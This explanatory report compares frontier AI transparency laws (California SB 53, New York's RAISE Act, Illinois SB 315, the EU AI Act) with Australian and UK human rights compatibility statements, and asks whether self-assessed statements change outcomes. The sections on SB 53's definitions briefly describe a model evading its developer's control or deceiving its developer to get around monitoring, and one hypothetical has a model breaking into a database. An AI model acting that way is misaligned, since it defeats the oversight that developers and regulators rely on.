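# Do mandatory self-assessed compliance statements make frontier AI releases safer?

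## What a self-assessed compliance statement is and how it could affect safety

A compliance statement is a document in which the party responsible for a product or a bill states that it meets a standard. The statement is self-assessed when that party also judges whether the standard is met, as when a government department assesses its own minister's bill or a company assesses its own artificial intelligence (AI) model. Legislators who make such statements mandatory hope that people will handle a risk better if they have to account for it in writing.

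Several recent AI laws depend on that bet. The best known is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026. It requires developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models, to publish their own account of how they manage catastrophic risks. In its analysis of the bill, a California Assembly committee described a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency for both safety and accountability. No law of this kind has been in force for long, but parliaments have used a similar requirement since the late 1990s. In the UK, and in Australia since 2012, a minister who introduces a bill must address in writing whether it is compatible with a list of human rights. This statement of compatibility is examined by a scrutiny committee, a parliamentary committee that checks bills and their statements and reports to parliament.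 Researchers have had time to study how these statements affected legislation, so they are a useful comparison for the newer AI documents, provided we keep track of where the two differ.

### The AI documents

A frontier AI framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from its most capable models. SB 53 requires a large developer to write its own framework, put it into practice and post it on its website, according to the bill's official digest, reproduced by the Californian news organisation CalMatters. *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the security of unreleased model weights and internal deployment among the subjects a framework must cover. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before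 or without public release.

In a system card, a developer reports one model's capabilities, the safety tests it ran and the safeguards it added. The "transparency report" that SB 53 requires covers much of the same information. A developer promises in its framework to test for certain dangers and to respond in certain ways, then reports in the system card what it found for that model. The two documents amount to a compliance statement only when taken together, because the framework sets the standard that the developer claims in the card to have met.

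The safety case, which is older and more demanding, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists its usual parts as claims, arguments and evidence. For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon, and offer low scores on a set of biology questions as evidence. The argument gives the reasons for thinking that a model with those scores would also fail to help a real person with a real laboratory. Developers can easily leave the argument out. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise one published AI safety case template in which a claim of no novel cyberattack risk rests directly on evidence, with no argument to connect them.

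Feakins and colleagues trace the formal safety case to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers there and in aviation came to treat it as a document that they start when development begins and maintain until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues criticize much of the work on AI safety cases for starting with a finished model and then looking for reasons to deploy it. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout its design, and the fact that test aircraft have not crashed is only a small part of the case. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a case that merely confirms a decision already made.

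### From draft to vote in Australia

Australia has no national bill of rights. Adam Fletcher, in *Human Rights Scrutiny in the Australian Parliament*, recounts that a national consultation recommended a Human Rights Act, but the government at the time rejected it, preferring to leave the assessment of new laws to Parliament. The standard still comes from outside the government, because the *Human Rights (Parliamentary Scrutiny) Act 2011* defines "human rights" as the rights in seven international treaties, including the two general covenants on civil and economic rights and the conventions on torture, children and disability.

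Officials in the department developing the bill draft the statement, and the minister approves it. The Attorney-General's Department offers templates and a flowchart in *Statements of Compatibility*, but it does not have to clear the statement, and there is no prescribed form. Every bill needs a statement, including bills with no bearing on rights and bills from ordinary members. Legally, the statement is an "expression of opinion" by the sponsor, who presents it to the House as part of the bill's explanatory memorandum.

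The Parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights (PJCHR) takes over once the bill is before Parliament. At full membership, it has six senators and six members of the House of Representatives, none of whom may be a minister. A small secretariat and an outside legal adviser support it. In *Guidance note 1*, the committee asks departments to set out, for each measure that limits a right, the specific problem the measure addresses, evidence that it would work, and whether anyone considered a less restrictive alternative.

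Most bills receive only an initial review. In its first *Human rights scrutiny report* of 2026, published on 4 February, the committee covered 22 newly introduced bills and commented on three. It may let a bill pass without comment even if the bill's statement is inadequate. If a bill limits a right, the committee checks whether the limit has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate objective, is capable of achieving that objective and is proportionate to it. If the statement leaves any of these points unclear, the committee writes to the minister, typically with a two-week deadline, and publishes the reply.

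The Freedom of Information Amendment Bill 2025 went through each of these steps. The government wanted to let agencies refuse any request for documents that would take more than 40 hours to process, and to allow application fees. It argued that the volume of requests was slowing the system down and drawing money away from other services. The committee asked the Attorney-General for more information, and in February it concluded that it could not find a legitimate objective. The Attorney-General had not shown that rising volume caused the delays, and had not named any service that was losing money to these requests. On effectiveness, the committee saw a risk that more refusals would lead to more appeals, which would use up the time saved. On proportionality, it pointed out that a request might take more than 40 hours only because the government's records were in disorder.

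The committee can issue reports like this one, but it cannot amend or reject a bill. Parliament does not have to wait for the committee's report either. On 29 October 2025, the government amended a social security bill to allow the cancellation of welfare payments to people wanted for serious violent or sexual offences. The committee published its questions about this power on 26 November, the same day the bill finally passed both Houses, and gave its final view in the same February report. Under the 2011 Act, a law is still valid if the bill's sponsor presented no statement, and a statement does not bind any court.

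### Section 19 in the United Kingdom

The British duty is shorter and falls on an individual minister. Section 19 of the UK Parliament's *Human Rights Act 1998* requires the minister in charge of a bill to make one of two statements before Second Reading, the first main debate. The minister can state that in his or her view the bill is compatible with the Convention rights, which come from the European Convention on Human Rights. Otherwise the minister must say that he or she cannot make that statement but that the government "nevertheless wishes the House to proceed with the Bill". The UK government's *Guide to Making Legislation* (2025) requires the minister to sign the statement. It appears on the bill itself, and a minister makes a new one when the bill moves to the second House, to take account of amendments. Bills introduced by members who are not ministers are exempt.

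British ministers also have a defined threshold for signing a positive statement, which Jack Straw, then Home Secretary, explained in a written parliamentary answer (Hansard, 1999). Lawyers must consider the bill more likely than not to survive a challenge in the domestic courts and in the European Court of Human Rights. Respectable legal arguments alone are not enough. The positive statement is therefore a prediction that a court may later test. An Australian minister makes no such prediction, because federal courts do not rule on whether Acts comply with the seven treaties.

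A minister who uses the negative form does not concede that the bill breaches anyone's rights. Ministers most often use it when the first House has added an amendment that the government opposes.

British departments write two assessments of a bill, one confidential and one public, which matters for the comparison with AI. The confidential legal memorandum goes to a cabinet committee and must give a "full and frank" account of the legal risk, including the weak points in the department's position. The public assessment explains why the department considers the bill compatible. It appears in the bill's explanatory notes or a separate memorandum, and also goes to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. The Joint Committee can ask for more information, but it starts without the government's estimate of how likely it is to lose a legal challenge.

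### How a statement could improve an outcome

A self-assessed compliance statement improves safety only if someone acts differently because of it. This can happen in four ways, which leave very different evidence.

Writing a compliance statement may lead its author to find a problem. An official who has to explain why no milder measure would do may notice that one would. The Australian government expected this kind of effect in 2010, when it said the scheme would encourage "early and ongoing consideration of human rights issues". Similarly, a team at an AI company might run a test for dangerous capabilities because the framework calls for it, get a bad result and add a safeguard. Showing that this happens would take testimony from those involved and dated internal material, such as successive drafts or test results from before the release decision. Outsiders seldom get any of it. The published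 statement is poor evidence either way, since we would expect a clean one both from an author who fixed every problem and from one who looked for none. The effect also depends on when the statement is written. Adam Fletcher notes that by the time an Australian bill reaches Parliament, several senior officials and at least one minister have signed it off. Officials who write the statement after that point can learn little from it that they are still free to use.

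A reviewer may find what the author missed or left out. In AI the equivalent is external review, in which people outside the company examine a developer's safety claims. The effects of review are easier to trace, and Charlotte Fletcher and Anita Coles (2022) give an example in *Reflections on the 10th anniversary of the Parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights*. In July 2021 the Australian government made regulations under which a minister could publish a list of employers considered unsafe for working holidaymakers. The PJCHR put six questions to the minister in August, and in October it recommended that employers receive written reasons and a right of reply. In March 2022 the minister registered a replacement that gave employers reasons and at least 28 days to respond. This is good evidence that the review had an effect, because the change followed the committee's objection and matched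 it, and the government's explanatory material acknowledged the committee's concerns. The committee shares the credit, though, because the government also named a second scrutiny committee.

Without that kind of acknowledgement, the inference is much weaker. For example, the PJCHR published its adverse report on the freedom of information bill on 4 February 2026, and the Australian Parliament's page for the *Freedom of Information Amendment Bill 2025* records that the bill left the Senate's agenda on 5 March. Senator Katy Gallagher, who withdrew it for the government, said that it "does not have the support of the Senate", according to the transcript on OpenAustralia (2026). The broadcaster SBS reported that the Opposition, the Greens, independents and transparency groups had all attacked the bill. The committee may have given these critics arguments or merely agreed with them. Telling which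 would require something like a previously undecided senator citing the report as the reason for a vote.

Publication may also provoke a reaction from a court, a regulator, voters or customers. British law gives courts some power to react, because public authorities act unlawfully if they breach Convention rights and courts must interpret legislation as compatible with those rights as far as they can. In Australia, a judge may use a statement to resolve an ambiguity in an Act, but can do little more with it. California's legislature was counting on the state to react when it wrote that reporting enables government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" if dangerous capabilities emerge (findings reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). Evidence of this effect would be an enforcement action, a judgment or a lost contract based on something in the statement,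 followed by a change in the product or the law. Any such reaction requires a statement specific enough for a reader to object to.

Finally, an author who expects any of these things may change course in advance. A department may drop a clause that it knows the committee will criticise, or a company may delay a model because the system card would look bad. This could be the largest effect, but it is the hardest to observe, because success means that a bill is never introduced. Interviews with drafters would help, as would comparisons of similar bills from before and after a scheme began, or from places with and without one. Counting objections would not help, because the count also depends on the committee's threshold for comment. The PJCHR examined 2,254 bills in its first ten years and commented on 602 of them (27%), with a larger share at the start than later. Fletcher and Coles attribute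 the decline partly to better-informed departments and partly to the committee, which at first commented on even harmless bills to explain its role and later raised its threshold. A department can also respond to expected criticism by improving the statement without changing the bill.

### Where bills and models differ

| | Bills | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can inspect | The full text, from the day of introduction | The released product, and whatever test results the developer publishes |
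| Source of the standard | International treaties | Largely the developer's own framework |
| Author of the statement | The minister or member sponsoring the bill | The developer |
| Who makes the final decision | Parliament, by vote | The developer |
| Way back from a mistake | Parliament can amend or repeal the law | The developer can withdraw a model it hosts; nobody can recall released weights |

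The difference in access probably matters most for review. Anyone with legal training can redo the assessment of a bill using only the bill and its statement. To redo a developer's assessment, a reviewer needs the model, sometimes in a version without its safeguards, and the test data, which the developer may have good reason to keep secret if the questions concern weapons. However, Adam Fletcher observes that it is often impossible to reach a firm conclusion about a bill's effect on rights, because so much depends on how police or welfare officials later apply it. A model's effects similarly depend on its users.

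A minister cannot rewrite a treaty when a bill conflicts with it, but a developer can usually revise a framework it wrote itself. Treaty standards are still vague, and lawyers can argue at length about what is "proportionate".

Bills and AI releases differ sharply in who formally decides whether they go ahead, but less so in practice, because a government normally controls the lower house. The freedom of information bill passed there in November 2025 but stopped in the Senate, where the government needed votes from either the Greens or the Coalition, the main opposition grouping. A company that has written a favourable system card does not need a comparable second approval.

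The PJCHR delivered its final view on the cancellation power ten weeks after the vote, and Parliament can still act on it. Repealing the power would end the harm, though it would not undo the months that someone had already spent without welfare payments. Similarly, a developer that serves a model from its own computers can add a safeguard or switch the model off after release. But if it has let the public download the weights, people who already have copies can keep running them even if a warning comes ten weeks later.

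## What the law requires frontier AI developers to state

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publicly answer a fixed list of questions, but lets them decide what to commit to in their answers. The state can fine a developer that doesn't follow its own commitments. New York and Illinois have copied most of the Californian text and added to it. The European Union's rules are stricter, since a regulator can check developers' claims itself and, as a last resort, order a model off the market.

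### Who and what SB 53 covers

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the enacted text, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must write a framework, so a start-up with billions in investment but revenue below that threshold could train one of the world's most capable models without writing one. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about each model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clause mentions only large developers, so a smaller one that ignored these duties would face no fine under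 the Act.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. Because of the oversight condition, a criminal gang that closely supervised a model while using it to shut down a power grid would seem to fall outside the definition, even if the damage exceeded $1 billion.

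### The framework and the duty to follow it

SB 53 requires the framework to cover ten subjects. Two are the security of model weights and internal use. The developer must also describe how it draws on national and international standards, defines the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, applies safeguards based on its tests, and reviews all this when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The remaining subjects are its use of outside assessors, its response to incidents, the internal governance meant to put the framework into practice, and its process for revising the framework.

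For each subject, the Act requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. For example, one company might set its threshold for a dangerous model at the point where the model helps a biology student get further with a laboratory protocol than a search engine would, while another might set it at the point where the model can guide a complete novice from start to finish. Both have described an approach, and the Act does not rule out the second threshold as too high. The Act also does not set a level of risk above which a developer must hold a model back.

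A large developer violates the Act if it fails to comply with its own framework, even if no harm follows. This is the main legal change from the earlier, voluntary frameworks. It lets outsiders check whether developers have kept their promises, including those they have allegedly already broken. It also makes precise promises riskier to publish than vague ones.

A developer can also change its framework. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The Act doesn't require approval or advance notice. A company could therefore loosen a threshold on the first of the month, release a model under the new rule on the tenth, and publish the rule and its reasons on the thirtieth. However, it would have to publish the model's transparency report on the tenth, and an attentive reader might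 notice that the report differs from the framework still published at that point.

### The report at release

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report must give the developer's website, a means of contact, and the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions, none of which has much to do with danger. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. It can put all this in a system card.

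The Act requires a large developer to summarise what its tests found, but not to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable or explain why it went ahead with the release. A safety case would need that argument, along with more evidence than the Act requires.

A developer must not publish "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. For a large developer, the ban also covers statements about its compliance with its own framework. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a company reports that its model cannot help make a nerve agent, and a month later a researcher finds a prompt that gets the recipe. The company has not violated the ban, which is aimed at lying and carelessness, if its tests were honest and reasonably thorough.

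Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The Act has no routine procedure for a state official to read the unredacted version and judge whether the redactions were necessary.

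### What goes to the state privately

A developer needs no transparency report for a model it uses only internally, because the duty depends on making the model available to third parties. Instead, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do this every three months unless it specifies another "reasonable schedule." These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

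Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. From January 2027, the Office will publish an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information about these incidents.

The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of model weights and loss of control over a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts. The only category that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If a model broke into another company's database and injured nobody, its developer would probably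 have to report it to the state only if the incident fit that last category.

Employees may know more than these documents reveal. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for making such reports anonymously. These protections matter more because the Act does not provide for regular inspections.

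A company can be penalized for failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to follow its framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. For the smallest company subject to it, each penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

### The case for "trust but verify"

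The phrase comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor's expert working group wrote before the legislature passed SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, gives the fullest defence of the idea. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes so fast that a government acting early may lock in rules that do not work, while a government that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. The paper proposes using the law to produce evidence. Companies would design their own safety practices, since they hold much of the technical expertise, and disclose the evidence behind them. Public bodies would verify the companies' claims, and lawmakers would later use what everyone has learned to write better rules.

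John Bailey reaches a similar view in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank generally wary of regulation. He argues that lawmakers should start by requiring disclosure, because detailed rules would soon fall behind the technology.

This is a reasonable argument for letting companies write the first draft of the standard. If a legislature had set a list of required tests in 2023, it would probably have chosen the wrong ones. But the argument also depends on outside scrutiny, and SB 53 provides only some. California's officials receive incident reports and summaries, and the Attorney General can sue over a false statement, but nobody outside the company has to repeat a test or examine the evidence behind a system card. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, but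 the enacted law dropped them. The California Assembly committee had chosen that date to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". One of them has since joined the state office that receives the reports, and another has joined Anthropic, one of the companies that file them.

Critics think the law should include a duty to be safe. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues for requiring developers to have reasonable safeguards and to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. This would give the state recourse against a company that kept every promise in a weak framework. The California legislature also acknowledged in its findings that "collective safety will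 depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but SB 53 contains no general duty to take such care.

### New York adds an office

New York came close to enacting such a duty. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The final version replaced nearly all of that text with California's. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the same pattern across the states, where the most demanding bills have failed and modest ones that mirror what the industry already does have become law.

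The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers the same companies and risks as SB 53, with the same ten subjects, 30-day rule, ban on false statements and grounds for redaction. However, New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" each one. The New York wording could give officials firmer grounds for rejecting a vague framework.

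Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final Act has no third-party audits and, unlike California's law, no whistleblower protections.

The larger difference is a dedicated office in the Department of Financial Services, which the large developers pay for. Any alternative schedule for the confidential summaries on internal use needs the office's agreement. The office can also write rules and may consider further reporting requirements, such as having developers submit their frameworks. How much the office adds depends on people the state is still hiring. In September, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul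 announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported that the office had just found its first full-time employee, and that the governor thought the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch". In November, the Attorney General announced a separate unit to enforce the Act, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026).

New York also forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts. The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day without one, but it has no power under the Act to refuse a statement because a model is dangerous.

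### Illinois adds an auditor

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Skadden. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, when large developers must file a disclosure statement much like New York's. The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later. The deadline for reporting incidents is again 72 hours and the fines match New York's, but Illinois kept the whistleblower protections.

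Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. The auditor must have experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents, though it can require auditors to read them on its premises and can limit the notes they take.

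The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes and explains any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state.

Illinois law sets a procedure for the verifying half of the Californian slogan, in which someone from outside compares the company's records with its claims. But that person still judges the company against its own framework and the rules about documents. If a developer promises to run three tests and runs them properly, it should pass, even if a fourth test would have revealed the danger. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* predicts that many frontier developers will follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, so companies that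 operate nationally may well apply the Illinois procedure everywhere.

### The European Union adds a regulator with access

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets out one way to meet these duties. The duties are binding but signing the Code is voluntary, and a company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies.

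A signatory writes a framework, as in California, and must define in it the level of risk it would accept. The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The company commits to go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable by its own criteria. For each model it writes a Model Report, which must justify that judgement in detail and name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. This is much closer to a safety case than anything in SB 53. Signatories also describe how they intend the model to behave, a commitment that Alan Chan examines in a 2026 policy brief for GovAI, a research institute. The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched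 and found nobody qualified.

Companies send most of this information to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The office receives the unredacted framework within five business days of its completion and the Model Report by the time the model is released. A company that acts in good faith and sends an interim report can submit the full Model Report up to 15 business days later. The public is entitled to less than in California, receiving only summaries of both documents, and only as far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

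The Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents range from two days for major disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Companies may still disagree about what the underlying law covers. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software package repository, and suggests that uncertainty about the scope of Article 55 may partly explain this.

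The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $20 billion in turnover could be fined up to $600 million. A provider still does not need the Commission's approval before it releases a model.

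### Who can stop a release

The US government has recently held up releases without using any of the state laws. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, in June 2026 federal officials effectively limited Anthropic's release of its Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. ARI calls this a de facto licensing scheme and adds that no law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk.

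Congress has not yet settled what frontier AI developers must state. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, with the state laws. The draft would have overridden many of those laws, which led Bullock (2026) to call it "net-negative as written" in *Congress Should Do Something*. Three newer proposals would let the government block dangerous models without overriding stronger state laws, but none had become law by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) warns that any bill must survive a possible presidential veto.

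| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | The developer | The developer; a state office can add reporting rules | The developer | The Act requires risk mitigation; the developer defines acceptable risk |
| Who writes the statement | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Who reviews it | No routine reviewer; the Attorney General can sue | A state office; the Attorney General can sue | An auditor the developer hires; the Attorney General can sue | The AI Office, with outside evaluators for some models |
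| When | No set time; the report is due by release | No set time; the report is due by release | Every year from 2028 | From release, when the Model Report is normally due |
| Power to stop a release | None | None on safety grounds | None on safety grounds | No prior approval; the Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |

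## Whether compatibility statements changed legislation

Australian governments have rarely amended a bill because the PJCHR objected to it. They have been more willing to change delegated rules, which ministers and officials make under powers in an existing Act. When researchers can document a change to a bill or rule, the government was usually responding to the committee. There is little direct evidence that writing the statement of compatibility changed anything by itself. Officials may still remove problems while drafting because they know that a statement and a review will follow. The scheme's critics and defenders disagree mainly about how much weight to give that possibility.

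### The first four years

In *The First Four Years of Australia's Parliamentary Scrutiny Regime for Human Rights* (2016), Williams and Reynolds measured the scheme against the government's goals for it, which were better debate in Parliament, better laws and more public awareness of rights, without extra litigation. They concluded that the scheme had avoided extra litigation but achieved none of the other goals. Courts had mentioned it in only four cases, though we would also expect few mentions if nobody took the scheme seriously.

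To measure the effect on laws, the study examined all 95 findings by the committee, up to 4 January 2016, that a bill or delegated rule was, or might be, incompatible with human rights. It ruled out an effect for 69 of them (73%). In each of these cases, Parliament or a minister enacted the text exactly as proposed, or the committee reported too late because the bill had already passed, lapsed, failed or been withdrawn by the government.

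People with inside knowledge told Williams and Reynolds that many of the remaining 26 findings had also made no difference. The two researchers could identify only a few that certainly had.

This method is better at ruling out effects than at finding them. Its 69 failures also combine two problems, since some ministers ignored an objection and others never received one in time. The total of 95 is not a consistent measure of how many bad laws the government proposed, because the committee stopped making unequivocal findings of incompatibility for a period after the government installed a new chair. Still, an unchanged text is strong evidence that the committee had no effect on it, and even if all 26 doubtful cases had been successes, the committee would have failed to change the outcome nearly three times out of four.

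Williams and Reynolds also searched the parliamentary record for substantive references to the committee or to statements of compatibility. They found 32 in the House of Representatives and 74 in the Senate over four years, and four members made about a third of them. The committee published 6,662 pages of reports in that time, about 63 for each reference.

An update by Reynolds, Hall and Williams (2020), *Australia's human rights scrutiny regime*, was slightly more positive about the scheme's effect on debate, but not about its effect on laws. They found that the scheme had contributed to dialogue between lawmakers about human rights but was "failing to deliver better substantive human rights outcomes".

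Adam Fletcher reached a similar result for 2019 to 2021. More than 400 bills passed both Houses in those years, and the committee found that at least 72 raised human rights concerns. He identified only two that the government appeared to have amended as a direct result, one on police powers at airports and the other on a radioactive waste site. He counted 29 that passed without amendment after an adverse final report, and most of the others passed before the committee had finished. The figure of 29 is probably a little high, because his examples include the radioactive waste bill and an intelligence bill that the government amended while crediting a different committee. Reclassifying a few bills would not change the overall result.

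### Hutchinson's objection to the criteria

Zoe Hutchinson, a principal research officer in the committee's secretariat, thinks critics have judged the committee by the wrong standard. In *The Role, Operation and Effectiveness of the Commonwealth Parliamentary Joint Committee* (2018), she argues that it cannot ensure that laws comply with human rights, because it sees a bill only after its introduction and has no power to stop it, so it should not be called ineffective for failing to do so. She also doubts that anyone can reliably tell when a committee has caused an amendment, because ministers often hear the same criticism from several sources.

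Hutchinson prefers to judge the committee by whether it informs Parliament, gets explanations from ministers and makes attention to human rights more systematic. Before the 2011 Act, nobody proposing a federal law had to consider its human rights implications. She gives the example of police cooperation with countries that have the death penalty. At the committee's request, the minister provided the Australian Federal Police's internal guidelines, and the committee published them. The committee still had concerns about the police powers, but the public could read the safeguards.

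She also argues that four years was too short a trial. Research on the UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights found only 23 substantive references to its reports in parliamentary debates during its first five years, but more than 1,000 in the next five. By comparison, Australia's 106 mentions in four years were a promising start. Williams and Reynolds also left out references in the hearings and reports of other parliamentary committees, where members regularly draw on the PJCHR's analysis.

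Hutchinson is more persuasive about debate than about laws. The Attorney-General who introduced the scheme told Parliament that it would "deliver improved policies and laws", so Williams and Reynolds were judging the scheme by the government's own promise. A committee could inform every member and exchange hundreds of letters with ministers without changing any law. Its lack of formal power would explain that result, but the people affected by those laws would be no better off.

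Hutchinson accepts that the committee's reports have not routinely led to traceable amendments, but she gives one clear example. A 2015 bill extended social security to Australian permanent residents on Norfolk Island, an Australian territory in the Pacific, but excluded those who were New Zealand citizens. The committee questioned the exclusion on equality grounds. The assistant minister noted its concerns and agreed to give New Zealanders on the island the same access as those on the mainland.

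A former member of the committee's staff, replying online to Williams and Reynolds, suggested that part of the problem was that advocacy groups had not made full use of the committee's findings in their campaigns. A few years later, two outside organisations approached the committee directly about the treatment of people in aged care.

### Restraints in aged care

In April 2019, the Australian government registered rules on when aged-care homes could restrain residents, physically or with drugs. Human Rights Watch and Victoria's Office of the Public Advocate wrote to the Parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights (PJCHR) with concerns about the rules. Fletcher and Coles describe what followed in their review of ten years of the committee's work.

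The committee opened an inquiry in July, received 17 submissions and held a public hearing. The rules had taken effect at the start of July, but either House could still veto them for a limited time, which is called disallowance in Australia. In September, Senator Nick McKim gave notice, on the committee's behalf, of a motion to disallow them. This kept the veto available for another 15 sitting days while the committee finished its work.

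In November it recommended that homes try all the alternatives before using restraint, obtain informed consent and report every type of restraint they use. The government supported the majority's recommendations in principle and amended the rules. The amended rules made clear that restraint must be a last resort, referred to state and territory laws on consent, and required a review after 12 months. Fletcher and Coles do not list a duty to report among the changes.

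Adam Fletcher calls this "a rare victory for human rights scrutiny", and the evidence for it is good. The committee made specific recommendations, the government formally responded to them, and the amendments addressed some of the same issues. There is weaker evidence that the committee influenced the stricter 2021 law, which required informed consent and the least restrictive form of restraint for the shortest time. A royal commission into aged care had already recommended new legislation, although the lawyers assisting it had named the committee's inquiry as one of three things that should inform that legislation. The committee asked whether the 2021 bill took full account of its earlier recommendations, but Parliament passed the bill before the minister replied.

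### The data-sharing bill

The Data Availability and Transparency Bill is the most striking of the bills in the ten-year review. The government introduced it in December 2020 to create a scheme for sharing government-held data with accredited organisations. In February 2021 the PJCHR asked the minister ten questions about privacy. The committee reported in March that the scheme might still limit privacy more than its purpose justified, and recommended specific amendments.

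A Senate committee examining the bill at the same time devoted a chapter of its report to the PJCHR's analysis. It recommended that the government consider stronger privacy protections, particularly for removing details that identify people. The bill passed in March 2022 with 251 government amendments.

That total is a poor measure of the PJCHR's influence. Fletcher and Coles describe the amendments as only partly a response to its concerns, and a minister told Parliament that the government had considered the views of several committees. An amendment can also be anything from a corrected word to a new part of the scheme.

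The content of the amendments is better evidence. The amended bill created a way for individuals to complain to the commissioner in charge of the scheme, which closely matched a specific PJCHR recommendation. The government also added a rule that shared data must not include personal information unless an exception applied. The PJCHR and the Senate committee can both claim some credit for that rule.

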